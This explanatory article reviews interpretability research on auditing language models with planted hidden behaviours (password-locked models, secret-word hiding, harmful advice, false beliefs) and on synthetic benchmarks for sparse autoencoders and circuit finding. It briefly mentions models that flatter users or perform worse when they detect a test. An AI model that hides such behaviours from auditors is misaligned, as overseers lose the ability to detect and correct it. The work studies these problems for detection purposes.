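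One reader replied that every known way of training language models, apart from the initial training on web text, is narrow to some extent. Another answered that this is a matter of degree and that researchers' fine-tuning is narrower than the companies'. A third reader had worked on "password-locked" models, which perform a task well only when the prompt contains a password. The reader's team had compared fine-tuning with training from scratch on a toy task and found the fine-tuned lock more fragile. The reader guessed that the team's main results therefore understated the number of examples needed to recover the hidden ability by a factor of two to ten. This estimate is rough and rests on one toy task, but the experiment did compare two ways of planting the same behaviour.

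### Quirks that show up in unrelated text

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) tested the salience argument in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, using 33 models with planted behaviours and 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had been trained to treat false claims as true, six had been trained on harmful advice about subjects such as medicine or finance, and six had been trained to play a guessing game in which they hid a secret word. The last had acquired a preference for cats from training on lists of numbers generated by another model with the same preference.

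A language model reads text as tokens, and at each layer it represents each token as a long list of numbers, its activation. Minder and colleagues ran the original model and the fine-tuned model on the same 10,000 samples of ordinary text that had nothing to do with the quirk. For each of the first five token positions, they calculated

activation difference = (average activation in the fine-tuned model) − (average activation in the original model)

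They used the middle layer of each model. If fine-tuning affected only how the model handles cake recipes, this difference should contain little about cakes, because few of the samples would mention them.

They read the difference in three ways. The logit lens feeds it into the model's final step, which normally turns activations into next-token predictions, and lists the resulting tokens. Patchscope inserts it into a short prompt that repeats each word, then records which word the model produces. Steering adds a multiple of the difference to the model's activations while it answers unrelated requests.

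The quirks were easy to see. The steered cat-loving model wrote about a "cozy cat coffee" when asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist. The top Patchscope tokens for a model trained on risky financial advice included "stocks", "options" and "investments". Between 20% and 80% of the top 20 Patchscope tokens were relevant to the fine-tuning data, depending on the model and type of quirk.

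Minder and colleagues then gave these readings to an investigator based on GPT-5, which could also send prompts to the original and fine-tuned models. A judge graded its guesses from 1 to 5. For a false belief, a grade of 2 meant the investigator had found the general subject, such as cake baking, and higher grades required specific false facts.

| What the investigator had | Grade of 2 or more | Grade of 4 or more |
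|---|---|---|
| Activation readings and 5 prompts | 91% | 30% |
| Activation readings only | 82% | 24% |
| 50 prompts, no activation readings | 39% | 1% |

The readings clearly helped, but the 91% success rate is for finding roughly the right subject. An auditor who learns that a model's fine-tuning involved cakes still has to discover that the oven temperatures it gives are wrong. In a real audit, the subject alone would only sometimes be a valuable lead, since a model fine-tuned on medicine could be a useful specialist or a dangerous one.

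### Why the traces are there

Minder and colleagues suspected overfitting, meaning that the models had learned something that helps on the fine-tuning data and hurts elsewhere. If every document is about cakes, a model can reduce its error by making cake-related words a little more likely everywhere. To test this, they removed the trace and measured the effect. They split each activation in the fine-tuned model into the part that lies along the activation difference δ and everything else, then replaced the first part with its value in the original model:

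new activation = P × (original activation) + (I − P) × (fine-tuned activation), where P = δδᵀ / ‖δ‖²

Multiplying by P keeps only the part along δ, and multiplying by I − P keeps the rest.

In all three models they tested, this made predictions worse on the fine-tuning documents. On ordinary text, it made predictions better for a Qwen model and a Llama model, as expected from overfitting. For a Gemma model, it made them slightly worse, but replacing an arbitrary direction did so by about as much, so the Gemma result is little evidence for or against overfitting.

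The researchers also compared the fine-tuned models with versions from before the developers had trained them to be chat assistants. The difference then included all of the chat training as well as the quirk, but the investigator did about as well as before. The small amount of narrow training at the end had left a trace that was easier to read than that of the much broader training before it.

In the second, they applied the same readings to ordinary chat training with no quirk, and found little or no trace. This is probably their most relevant result for naturally trained models, because it shows that the clue that revealed the planted quirks is mostly missing after broad training. It doesn't show that the method would miss a harmful habit learned during chat training, because nobody had identified such a habit to test it on.

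They advise people who build planted-behaviour models to mix in as much unrelated data as possible while making sure the model keeps the quirk. They kept 40,000 documents about a false belief and added up to 80,000 samples of ordinary web text. Adding one ordinary sample for every ten documents made the traces much weaker. With equal amounts, the investigator's average grade never exceeded 2.

### The same quirk planted in seven ways

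Mixing made the quirks harder to find, but it also weakened some of them. In the Llama model, even the lowest level of mixing removed almost all of the traces and some of the false belief. A method may therefore do worse on such a model just because the quirk is weaker. AuditBench, another benchmark of planted behaviours, has the same problem. It includes several versions of each quirk, some harder to find than others, but doesn't make them equally strong.

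Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, controlled for this by planting the same quirks in different ways and adjusting the training until each version showed its quirk about equally often. The three quirks were the false beliefs about cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in any discussion of military matters. They planted each quirk in two small open models, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3, both with about a billion parameters.

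Six of the seven training methods add the quirk to a finished model, using example conversations, synthetic documents or preference pairs, each either alone or mixed with an equal amount of unrelated data. The seventh, which Szablewski and colleagues call integrated training, is meant to be closer to how a model might pick up a habit naturally. OLMo's developers published all its training data, including about 378,000 preference pairs used to turn it into an assistant. Szablewski and colleagues repeated that stage of training with up to 2.4% of the pairs showing the quirk, so the model learns the quirk along with everything else it learns at that stage. For Gemma, whose original data isn't public, they added a similar stage using OLMo's pairs.

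Combining three quirks, two models and seven methods gives 42 models with planted behaviours. Another 14 repeat the cake experiments on OLMo with the training data in a different order, and 5 use different data for the submarine quirk, for a total of 61.

### Matching the strength of the quirk

They measured strength with the quirk expression rate:

quirk expression rate = (responses that show the quirk) / (responses to prompts on the relevant subject)

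Each model answered 435 relevant prompts, such as questions about food for the Italian quirk, and a language model judged the answers. The researchers adjusted the learning rate and the number of training examples until the versions showed each quirk at similar rates. For OLMo, integrated training produced the cake quirk in 30.6% of relevant answers (3.2% in the original model), the Italian quirk in 11.5% (3.0%) and the submarine quirk in 80.5% (20.7%). Nearly all the other versions came within six percentage points of the integrated-training rates. The Italian quirk is therefore weak, and even the original model mentions submarines fairly often.

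Szablewski and colleagues ran two more checks. On 1,000 prompts about other subjects, the models showed their quirk only 0.14% of the time on average. They also asked an investigator to guess the quirk from ordinary answers to unrelated prompts, without looking inside the model. The investigator nearly always failed, except on OLMo models that had learned the submarine habit from synthetic documents. They left those models and the matching Gemma models out of the main results.

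Matching is a clear improvement, but it equalises only how often a quirk appears. Two models might both mention submarines in 75% of military discussions, one in passing and the other at length. In a post about an earlier, 54-model version of *The Model Organism Lottery*, the researchers suspected that such differences remained. They also matched each quirk at only one level of strength. Quirks with higher rates tended to be easier to find, but this could be due to their content rather than their rate, since mentions of submarines are easier to spot than a mild preference for pasta.

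### Four ways of reading the models

Szablewski and colleagues tried to find the quirks with four methods:

- Activation oracles are language models trained to answer questions in plain English about another model's activations.
- Steering adds the activation difference to the model while it writes about unrelated subjects, and an investigator compares the results with normal answers.
- The logit lens turns the activation difference into a list of likely tokens.
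- The Jacobian lens does the same but corrects for the way a model's representations change from layer to layer, so it works better on early layers.

They also tried sparse autoencoders, which gave little usable signal. The main tests used the difference between each model and the version from before preference training. This is fair to integrated training because the difference includes a full round of preference training for all seven methods.

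The methods found quirks much more easily in some models than in others, even when the quirks were equally strong. These are the results for the submarine quirk in OLMo with the logit lens. The score is the total probability of submarine-related words among the top 100 tokens.

| Training method | Answers that show the quirk | Logit lens score |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated training | 80.5% | 0.03 |
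| Preference pairs, mixed | 77.5% | 0.10 |
| Example conversations, mixed | 76.6% | 0.16 |
| Preference pairs alone | 74.9% | 0.21 |
| Example conversations alone | 75.2% | 0.69 |

The highest score is about 20 times the lowest, and the model that mentions submarines most often has the lowest score. A researcher who tested the logit lens on only one of these two models would conclude either that it works extremely well or that it barely works, depending on which model they chose.

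This order doesn't hold in general. The training method that made a quirk easiest to find varied between quirks, between reading methods, and sometimes between OLMo and Gemma. When the researchers used a language model to generate new training data for the submarine quirk, instead of adapting existing conversations, the quirk became generally harder to find and the order of the training methods changed. Shuffling the training data made little difference, so random noise from training is unlikely to explain the variation between methods. However, they tested shuffling only on the cake quirk, where scores had less room to vary because the quirk was hard to find in most versions.

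The most consistent result is that models made with integrated training had essentially the lowest or second-lowest score for every quirk, in both OLMo and Gemma, when tested with activation oracles and steering. If the order were random, activation oracles would produce that result in all six cases only about one time in a thousand, though the cases share data and aren't fully independent. On average, activation oracles led to the right quirk 10.8% of the time for integrated models, compared with 41.1% for all the directly trained models together.

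The logit lens is an exception to the general pattern for the Italian quirk in OLMo, where integrated training gave the highest score. This is weak evidence against the pattern, because the score comes from the middle layer, where Szablewski and colleagues found that none of the Italian scores rose above the level they would expect from noise.

It isn't clear why models with integrated training are harder to interpret. They see about 40 to 80 pairs without the quirk for each pair with it, while the other methods mix the two equally. The integrated OLMo runs also used a lower learning rate than most of the others, and they spread the quirk over a long period of training instead of adding it at the end. Any of these differences could explain the result, but only some of them make the model more like a naturally trained one.

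### Models that learn a quirk from another model

Szablewski and colleagues used the 61 models, and others merely prompted to act out a quirk, as teachers for 96 more models. In this process, called distillation, a clean model (the student) trains on the teacher's answers to a set of prompts. They paired OLMo teachers with Gemma students and vice versa, because a student built on the same base model as its teacher can pick up traits from data that seems unrelated to them. The model trained on lists of numbers acquired its preference for cats this way. They again matched each student's quirk expression rate to its teacher's.

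Quirks that had passed from a trained teacher to a student were much harder to find. These are the average success rates with activation oracles:

| Models | Quirk correctly identified |
|---|---|
| All directly trained models | 41.1% |
| All students of trained teachers | 16.3% |
| Students of teachers trained on example conversations | 28.9% |
| Students of teachers trained on synthetic documents | 21.7% |
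| Students of teachers trained separately on preference pairs | 6.0% |
| Students of teachers with integrated training | 4.8% |

The average fell for every quirk and both base models, by 5 to 55 percentage points. A student model whose teacher was trained on preference pairs is about as hard to interpret as a model with integrated training. It also takes little compute to make, because it doesn't require repeating a whole stage of a developer's training.

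Szablewski and colleagues suggest that quirks are easy to find partly because the training data has an unnatural style, which the model learns along with the quirk. A student trains only on its teacher's answers, which express the quirk in the teacher's normal style. This would also explain why the choice of teacher matters. Example conversations and synthetic documents may change a teacher's style more than preference pairs do, since the two answers in a pair differ mainly in the quirk.

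However, students of the prompted teachers were fairly easy to read, even though those teachers should also write in a mostly normal style. This counts somewhat against the explanation, but the comparison isn't clean because the prompted teachers showed the quirk more often on unrelated subjects, up to 12.5% of the time, and so did some of their students. An investigator could identify the quirk in some of those students from their ordinary answers alone.

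Another possible explanation is that the students' training data contained fewer examples of the quirk. The researchers kept all of a teacher's answers to relevant prompts, including those without the quirk, so for the Italian quirk, most of the answers a student learned from didn't favour Italian food. The student could then match its teacher's rate without every example training it to show the quirk.

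A benchmark on which methods score poorly is useful for exposing weak methods, but its difficulty doesn't make its models realistic. A planted quirk could be harder to find than a natural one, in which case the benchmark would understate how well methods work on naturally trained models.

### Why the studies disagree about mixing

The two experiments conflict on whether mixing in unrelated data makes a quirk harder to find. Minder and colleagues found that a small amount had a large effect. Szablewski and colleagues used ten times that proportion and found no consistent effect. In eight comparisons using activation oracles on OLMo, mixing made the quirk substantially harder to find in two and easier in two, and made little difference in four. The logit lens results leaned moderately towards quirks being harder to find after mixing, as in the submarine table, but many were too close to noise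 to use. Among the students, mixing lowered success by 17.4 percentage points when the teacher had learned from example conversations and raised it by 9.8 points when the teacher had learned from synthetic documents.

The experiments differ most obviously in whether they controlled for the strength of the quirk. Minder and colleagues kept the number of quirk documents fixed, so adding ordinary text could weaken the belief as well as hide it. Szablewski and colleagues changed the training to compensate for any weakening. For the cake quirk in OLMo, the model trained only on preference pairs saw 2,688 of them, while the mixed version saw 13,504, half of which had the quirk. The mixed model therefore saw about two and a half times as many examples of the quirk, which could cancel out the effect of diluting them.

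This can't be the whole explanation, because traces of the false beliefs still faded steadily in the Qwen and Gemma models as the amount of ordinary text increased, even though the beliefs themselves weakened much less there than in the Llama model.

The size of the training sets probably matters too. Minder and colleagues used 40,000 documents and found that using fewer left weaker traces even without mixing. Szablewski and colleagues used only 960 documents to plant the cake quirk in OLMo with documents alone. If the traces come from overfitting to a large, repetitive set of documents, their models may have had weaker traces for mixing to remove.

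The studies also mixed in different data and used different reading methods. Minder and colleagues tested mixing only with synthetic documents, adding web text. Szablewski and colleagues also added web text to synthetic documents, but for the other two kinds of training they used a dataset in which about 36% of the entries were duplicates. This repetition may make the added data less effective at broadening the training. Nobody has varied these factors one at a time, so it is hard to say how much each contributes.

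The results are reasonably consistent if mixing mainly removes the traces of heavy overfitting. Mixing would then have a large effect when the fine-tuning set is large and uniform, and little effect when the set is already small. People who build benchmarks should still mix in unrelated data, since doing so is easy and sometimes helps, but they can't assume that a mixed model is a harder test. They should also measure the strength of the quirk and try several ways of planting it, as Szablewski and colleagues recommend.

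### From planted quirks to natural ones

These experiments are good evidence that a method's score depends heavily on how researchers planted the behaviour. A success rate of 41% or 91% therefore partly reflects the test models, and it would be a mistake to expect the same rate on a naturally trained model. The experiments provide less evidence about rankings, because Szablewski and colleagues scored the four reading methods on different scales. Their main results can't show whether the best method on one kind of planted model is also the best on another.

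They also don't measure the gap between planted and natural behaviours, because someone planted every quirk in them. The case for a gap is an extrapolation from integrated training, which is somewhat closer to ordinary training than narrow fine-tuning is and usually makes quirks harder to find. Quirks from fully ordinary training may therefore be harder still to find. Szablewski and colleagues expect this trend to continue if researchers plant quirks at earlier stages of training, but they changed only one stage. In their post about *The Model Organism Lottery*, they say that integrated training "does not fully solve the issue" and that they expect fully realistic methods to give significantly different results.

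The extrapolation seems more likely right than wrong, especially since ordinary chat training left so little trace. But planted quirks could be no easier to find than some natural behaviours, and easier than others. A habit that developers accidentally reward in thousands of different situations might affect a model's activations everywhere, much as the planted quirks do. A habit that appears only in rare circumstances might leave no detectable trace in the model's activations on unrelated text.

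The test models also differ from those that people most want to audit. Szablewski and colleagues used models with only about a billion parameters, and a preference for Italian food is much simpler than a plan to deceive. Larger models might represent a behaviour more clearly, which would make it easier to detect, or in a way that makes it harder to detect. Minder and colleagues found readable traces of narrow training in models of up to 32 billion parameters, which suggests that such traces aren't limited to very small models, but they may still depend on the training being narrow.

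Most of the successes relied on comparing the model with an earlier version known to lack the quirk. Without that comparison, the highest logit lens score in the submarine table falls from 0.69 to about 0.00001 at the same layer. An auditor often has no such version. Even a company that kept earlier versions of its model may not have one without the habit if it developed gradually. Planted-behaviour benchmarks that allow the comparison therefore overstate what an auditor without an earlier version could do, even if natural habits are no harder to find than planted ones.

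Researchers can establish some natural behaviours independently, unlike the correct attribution for a photograph. If ordinary testing has already shown that a model flatters its users or performs worse when it detects a test, researchers could withhold that finding from an investigator and check whether the investigator's methods recover it. They could then plant the same behaviour at the same strength in a similar model and compare the scores. This would directly measure the difference in scores between planted and natural behaviours, but only for behaviours that someone had already noticed, which may be easier to find.

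## Can synthetic data be made realistic enough?

Researchers have tried to make artificial test cases more like natural models. Kim and colleagues put photographs behind their shapes, and Szablewski and colleagues planted quirks during a whole stage of ordinary training. This approach has gone furthest with sparse autoencoders, where researchers have built a synthetic model that reproduces specific findings from language models.

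A sparse autoencoder takes one of a language model's activations and rewrites it as a sum of a few learned directions:

activation ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

Each d is a direction in the autoencoder's dictionary. Each z, called a latent, is the strength of that direction in this activation. Training minimises the error while keeping nearly all the latents at zero.

The method assumes the linear representation hypothesis, which says that a language model has a direction for each concept and adds together the directions of the concepts present. An autoencoder helps to explain the model only if its directions match the model's, and training doesn't include a check for this because nobody knows the model's directions.

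### Good reconstruction without the right features

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested autoencoders on artificial activations built from known directions. Each activation was a sum of about 20 directions at varying strengths, taken from a set of 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space. The autoencoders' settings matched the data, with 3,200 latents and about 20 active at a time.

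The four sparse autoencoder designs tested differ mainly in how they limit the number of active latents. TopK keeps a fixed number of latents active for each input activation. BatchTopK fixes only the average number over a batch, and JumpReLU learns a threshold for each latent. Matryoshka also requires the first part of the dictionary to reconstruct activations without the rest, which encourages the latents in that part to represent general concepts.

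When every feature was equally common, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka explained about 67% of the variance in the activations but recovered almost none of the features. A feature counted as recovered if a learned direction had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it (1 means identical directions and 0 means directions at right angles). BatchTopK recovered 3 of the 3,200 features, while TopK recovered 99.9%, so the features were recoverable. Korznikov and colleagues attribute TopK's success to its strict limit on active latents, which allows fewer other solutions.

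Some concepts are much more common than others in real text, so another test gave the features unequal frequencies. All four designs then explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others recovered 7% to 9%, nearly all of them the most common ones. At least in this toy setting, the variance a design explains is therefore a poor guide to how many features it recovers.

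Korznikov and colleagues looked for the same problem in language models by training autoencoders on Gemma and Llama models while holding some of the autoencoders' parts at or near their random starting values. If the usual metrics measure whether an autoencoder has learned the right features, these partly trained versions should score much worse than fully trained ones. On predicting when latents are active from written descriptions, the partly trained versions scored 0.87 and the fully trained ones 0.90. On editing one fact without disturbing others, they scored 0.73 and 0.72 respectively.

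This is good evidence that the metrics are too easy to satisfy, but the handicapped versions could still learn a fair amount. In one, each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. That still allows a similarity of up to 0.6 with a useful direction perpendicular to that starting point.

The toy setup's features are also very crowded. With 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, a feature typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.36 with its closest neighbour. The features are unrelated to each other, so a design that uses relations between concepts has no advantage.

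### A synthetic model with 16,384 features

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, built a larger synthetic model to address these problems. It has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, and the typical similarity between closest neighbours is about 0.15. An average of 34 features are active at once. They added three kinds of structure:

- Unequal frequency. The most common features are active up to 40% of the time and the rarest 0.05%.
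- Hierarchy. Two-thirds of the features belong to 128 trees. A feature can be active only if its parent is, as "golden retriever" requires "dog", and only one child of the same parent can be active at a time.
- Correlation. Some features tend to appear together.

To produce the correlations, they draw a set of correlated random numbers g from a normal distribution, one for each feature, and switch on feature i if

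gᵢ > Φ⁻¹(1 − pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the feature's intended frequency and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a threshold. Leaving aside an adjustment for the hierarchy, the threshold is about 0.25 for a feature that should be active 40% of the time and 3.3 for one that should be active 0.05% of the time.

The recommended autoencoders have only 4,096 latents, because autoencoders for language models probably also have far fewer latents than there are features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso score them in two main ways. Direction recovery pairs each learned direction with a different true one and averages the cosine similarities. The F1 score measures how accurately each latent's activity signals that its closest feature is present.

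They report that the synthetic model reproduces five findings from language models:

- Matryoshka autoencoders represent features well despite poor reconstruction.
- Matching Pursuit autoencoders, which choose latents one at a time and subtract each one's contribution before choosing the next, do the reverse.
- Ordinary classifiers trained on labelled activations detect concepts better than latents do.
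- Allowing more active latents finds more true cases but adds false alarms.
- BatchTopK and JumpReLU perform about equally well.

The added realism changed which design looked best. TopK looked best in the simple toy, where Matryoshka was one of the failures. On SynthSAEBench, Matryoshka leads with an F1 of 0.88, and tests on language models also favour it.

The synthetic model also allows experiments that are impossible on a language model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso packed the same features into fewer dimensions, so their directions overlapped more. Most designs then explained less of the variance, but Matching Pursuit explained more, even though its F1 and direction recovery fell. It seems to use accidental overlaps between directions to reduce its error without learning the features.

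No autoencoder design recovered the features perfectly, even though the linear representation hypothesis was true of the synthetic data. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that the bottleneck is the autoencoders and not the hypothesis, but this goes too far, because autoencoders could have further trouble with a language model for which the hypothesis is false. Perfect recovery may also be impossible with so few latents. In a later experiment, even an autoencoder given the exact strengths of the features reached a direction recovery of only about 0.87.

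### Using the synthetic model to check metrics

Most work on autoencoders for language models relies on SAEBench, a set of tests that stand in for the unknown true features. In May 2026, Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, checked six of its metrics. Three of them can run on synthetic activations:

- Sparse probing trains a classifier on a handful of latents and measures its accuracy.
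- Targeted Probe Perturbation (TPP) trains a classifier for each of several related concepts, such as professions. It then switches off the latents most important to one classifier and measures how much more that classifier suffers than the others.
- Spurious Correlation Removal (SCR) trains a classifier on biased data, in which all the doctors might be men. It then switches off the latents most associated with gender and measures how much of the bias disappears.

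Chanin trained 35 autoencoders on SynthSAEBench and measured how well each metric correlated with direction recovery. He also trained four autoencoders on Gemma-2-2b and tracked the metrics during training, assuming that a good metric should improve.

| Metric | Latents used or switched off | Correlation with direction recovery, synthetic | Trend during training on Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing | 16 | 0.49 to 0.87 | Rises |
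| TPP | 10 | −0.03 | Rises slightly |
| TPP | 500 | 0.60 | Falls |
| SCR | 10 | 0.65 | Falls for two of the four |
| SCR | 500 | −0.64 | Falls |

Chanin recommends against using TPP and SCR, and the case against SCR is strong. Even at SCR's standard setting of 10 latents, a perfect autoencoder, built from the true features, scored below 11 of the 35 trained ones. With 500 latents, SCR gives worse autoencoders higher scores on synthetic data, and its scores fall during training on Gemma, so the synthetic and Gemma results agree.

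They agree less well on TPP. The synthetic results make it look useless with 10 latents and fairly good with 500, while on Gemma it improves with 10 and gets worse with 500. The synthetic model predicted correctly that TPP would be unreliable, but not when. (TPP's correlation with F1 was negative at both settings, so the mismatch depends partly on the definition of quality.)

The evidence from Gemma has its own weakness, because longer training doesn't guarantee a better autoencoder. In the toy setup built by Korznikov and colleagues, autoencoders became good at reconstruction without finding the features. A metric that falls during training is therefore suspect, but it could occasionally be right.

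### Do reproduced findings support new predictions?

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that because SynthSAEBench reproduces known results, its results transfer to language models. The argument has some merit, because they didn't program in the rankings of the autoencoder designs. They chose frequencies, a hierarchy and correlations, trained ordinary autoencoders, and got a pattern that researchers had already seen in language models. The pattern largely held when they changed the strength of the correlations, the frequencies and the depth of the hierarchy, so a prediction about which design is better may hold even though nobody knows the right values of these settings for a language model.

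A match is weaker evidence of realism if an unrealistic model would easily produce it too. Three of the five matches seem easy to produce. First, almost any detector that fires more often will catch more true cases and raise more false alarms. Second, a classifier trained on the right answers should beat a latent trained without them in nearly any synthetic model with linear features. Third, BatchTopK and JumpReLU were also about equal in the simple toy model.

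The results for Matryoshka and Matching Pursuit are more informative, because good reconstruction could easily have come with good features. But even the Matryoshka result may reflect circular design. When researchers built a hierarchy into the benchmark, they already knew that autoencoders struggle with hierarchies, and Matryoshka's nested dictionary suits that structure.

The evidence is also circular in another way. The findings that SynthSAEBench reproduces come largely from SAEBench, and Chanin then used SynthSAEBench to judge SAEBench's metrics. If some of those metrics are unreliable, matching their results is weaker evidence that the synthetic data is realistic.

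A more basic difficulty is that several synthetic models can reproduce the same known findings but give different results on a new test. In the audit, Chanin repeated the SCR test on three variants of SynthSAEBench, changing settings that had made little difference to the main pattern. SCR's correlation with direction recovery was 0.30 when features were active half as often, −0.10 when they were active 1.5 times as often, and 0.90 when their strengths varied more. Each figure comes from only five autoencoders, so some of the spread is probably chance. Adding a perfect autoencoder and three deliberately damaged ones narrows the range to between 0.13 and 0.64. Still, someone with only one variant could have concluded that SCR was excellent or useless, depending on which variant they had, and the known findings wouldn't have helped them choose the right one.

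Natural models may also have properties that nobody has thought to include in synthetic ones. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso call these "unknown unknowns" and consider them the most important limitation. One possible example is Cammarata's later claim that most neurons in a language model have one main function. SynthSAEBench gives features random directions, so they generally don't line up with single neurons. If Cammarata is right, the synthetic model differs from real language models in a basic way.

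The best test of a synthetic model is to use it to predict something new and check the prediction on a natural model. One of SynthSAEBench's developers tried this in *letting claude do autonomous research to improve saes* (2026). He told Claude, Anthropic's language model, to improve the benchmark score and let it run, making occasional suggestions. Claude raised the F1 score from 0.88 to 0.97, which matched the ordinary classifiers, and direction recovery from 0.78 to 0.84.

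One of Claude's ideas was to adapt a 2010 algorithm that refines the latents over several steps. The version that had worked on synthetic data seemed to fail in early tests on language models. With smaller refinements, the developer couldn't distinguish any benefit from noise. He thought some of the other changes would almost certainly help, but he hadn't shown that they did, and he suspected that Claude had partly fitted its design to one synthetic model.

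This is weak evidence against transfer, because SAEBench is too noisy to settle the question easily. In Chanin's audit, its metrics ranked very different autoencoders in broadly similar orders, with an average rank correlation of 0.44, but the average was only 0.08 for four similar versions of Matryoshka. When he trained each of those versions three times, the version that scored best on many metrics changed each time. A large part of a synthetic benchmark's appeal is that it can detect small improvements that a natural one can't, but researchers can't yet confirm those improvements on natural models.

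SynthSAEBench seems more trustworthy on questions close to the findings it reproduces, such as which of several very different designs learns better features. Its results on small adjustments, or on how a new metric will behave, are better treated as hypotheses.

### A known circuit next to four natural models

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) allows a more direct comparison for methods that look for the circuit behind a particular computation. It scores these methods on GPT-2 and on models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families. It also includes a small transformer with a known circuit, trained using the procedure behind *InterpBench*, a collection of 86 such models.

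All five models had the same task of completing sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with the right name. Each method gives every connection in the network an importance score. Mueller and colleagues report the probability that a connection in the known circuit scores higher than one outside it. A perfect method gets 1, and guessing gets about 0.5.

No such answer exists for the natural models, so they build circuits from the highest-scoring connections and replace the activity everywhere else with activity from an altered sentence. They then calculate

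faithfulness = (preference with the circuit − preference with nothing intact) / (preference of the full model − preference with nothing intact)

where the preference is how strongly the model favours the right name over the answer to the altered sentence. The final score is the average distance between faithfulness and 1 over many sizes of circuit, so 0 is best.

| Method | Known circuit (higher is better) | GPT-2 (lower is better) | Qwen | Gemma | Llama |
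|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG-activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| EAP, average activity | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| EAP, altered sentence | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| EAP-IG-inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| NAP-IG | 0.62 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.19 |
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.74 |
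| NAP | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.29 |
| Edge activation patching | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 | – | – |

(Edge activation patching changes each connection in turn and measures the effect. EAP estimates that effect from gradients, NAP does the same for neurons, and the IG versions borrow from Integrated Gradients. Information flow routes compares activity in different parts of the network without changing anything.)

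Seven methods, excluding random scores, have results on all five models. Their ranking on the known circuit has a Spearman correlation of 0.47 with their ranking on GPT-2, 0.62 with Llama, and 0.67 with both Qwen and Gemma. Correlations between the natural models range from 0.93 to 1.00. Results on the known circuit therefore partly predict the rankings on natural models, but much less well than results on any one natural model predict the rankings on the others.

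Much of the difference comes from one method, information flow routes. It ties with EAP-IG-inputs on the known circuit but does worse than random scores on Gemma and Llama, while EAP-IG-inputs is among the best methods on the naturally trained models.

The results also make it doubtful that, as a general rule, a method must pass a controlled test to work on natural models. *InterpBench* describes its models as a "worst-case analysis", meaning that a method that fails on them won't be faithful on the most advanced language models. NAP and edge activation patching both did worse than random scores on the known circuit, but NAP clearly beat random scores on all four natural models, and edge activation patching was the best method on GPT-2. These results don't disprove *InterpBench*'s claim, since the natural models tested are not the most advanced.

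Part of the disagreement may come from the scores rather than the models. The known-circuit score checks every connection individually, which puts a method like NAP at a disadvantage because it scores neurons. The natural score checks only whether the selected parts reproduce the model's behaviour. Mueller and colleagues also ran edge activation patching on fewer examples because it is so slow, and they suggest this as one reason for its uneven results.

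Scoring the known-circuit model by faithfulness as well would separate the two explanations. If the methods then ranked as they do on natural models, the choice of measure would explain the earlier difference, and otherwise the small transformer would. Researchers could run the same test on newer methods. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition that used MIB and drew eight new circuit-finding methods. Several matched or beat earlier methods on natural models, but the results include no known-circuit scores for any of the eight.
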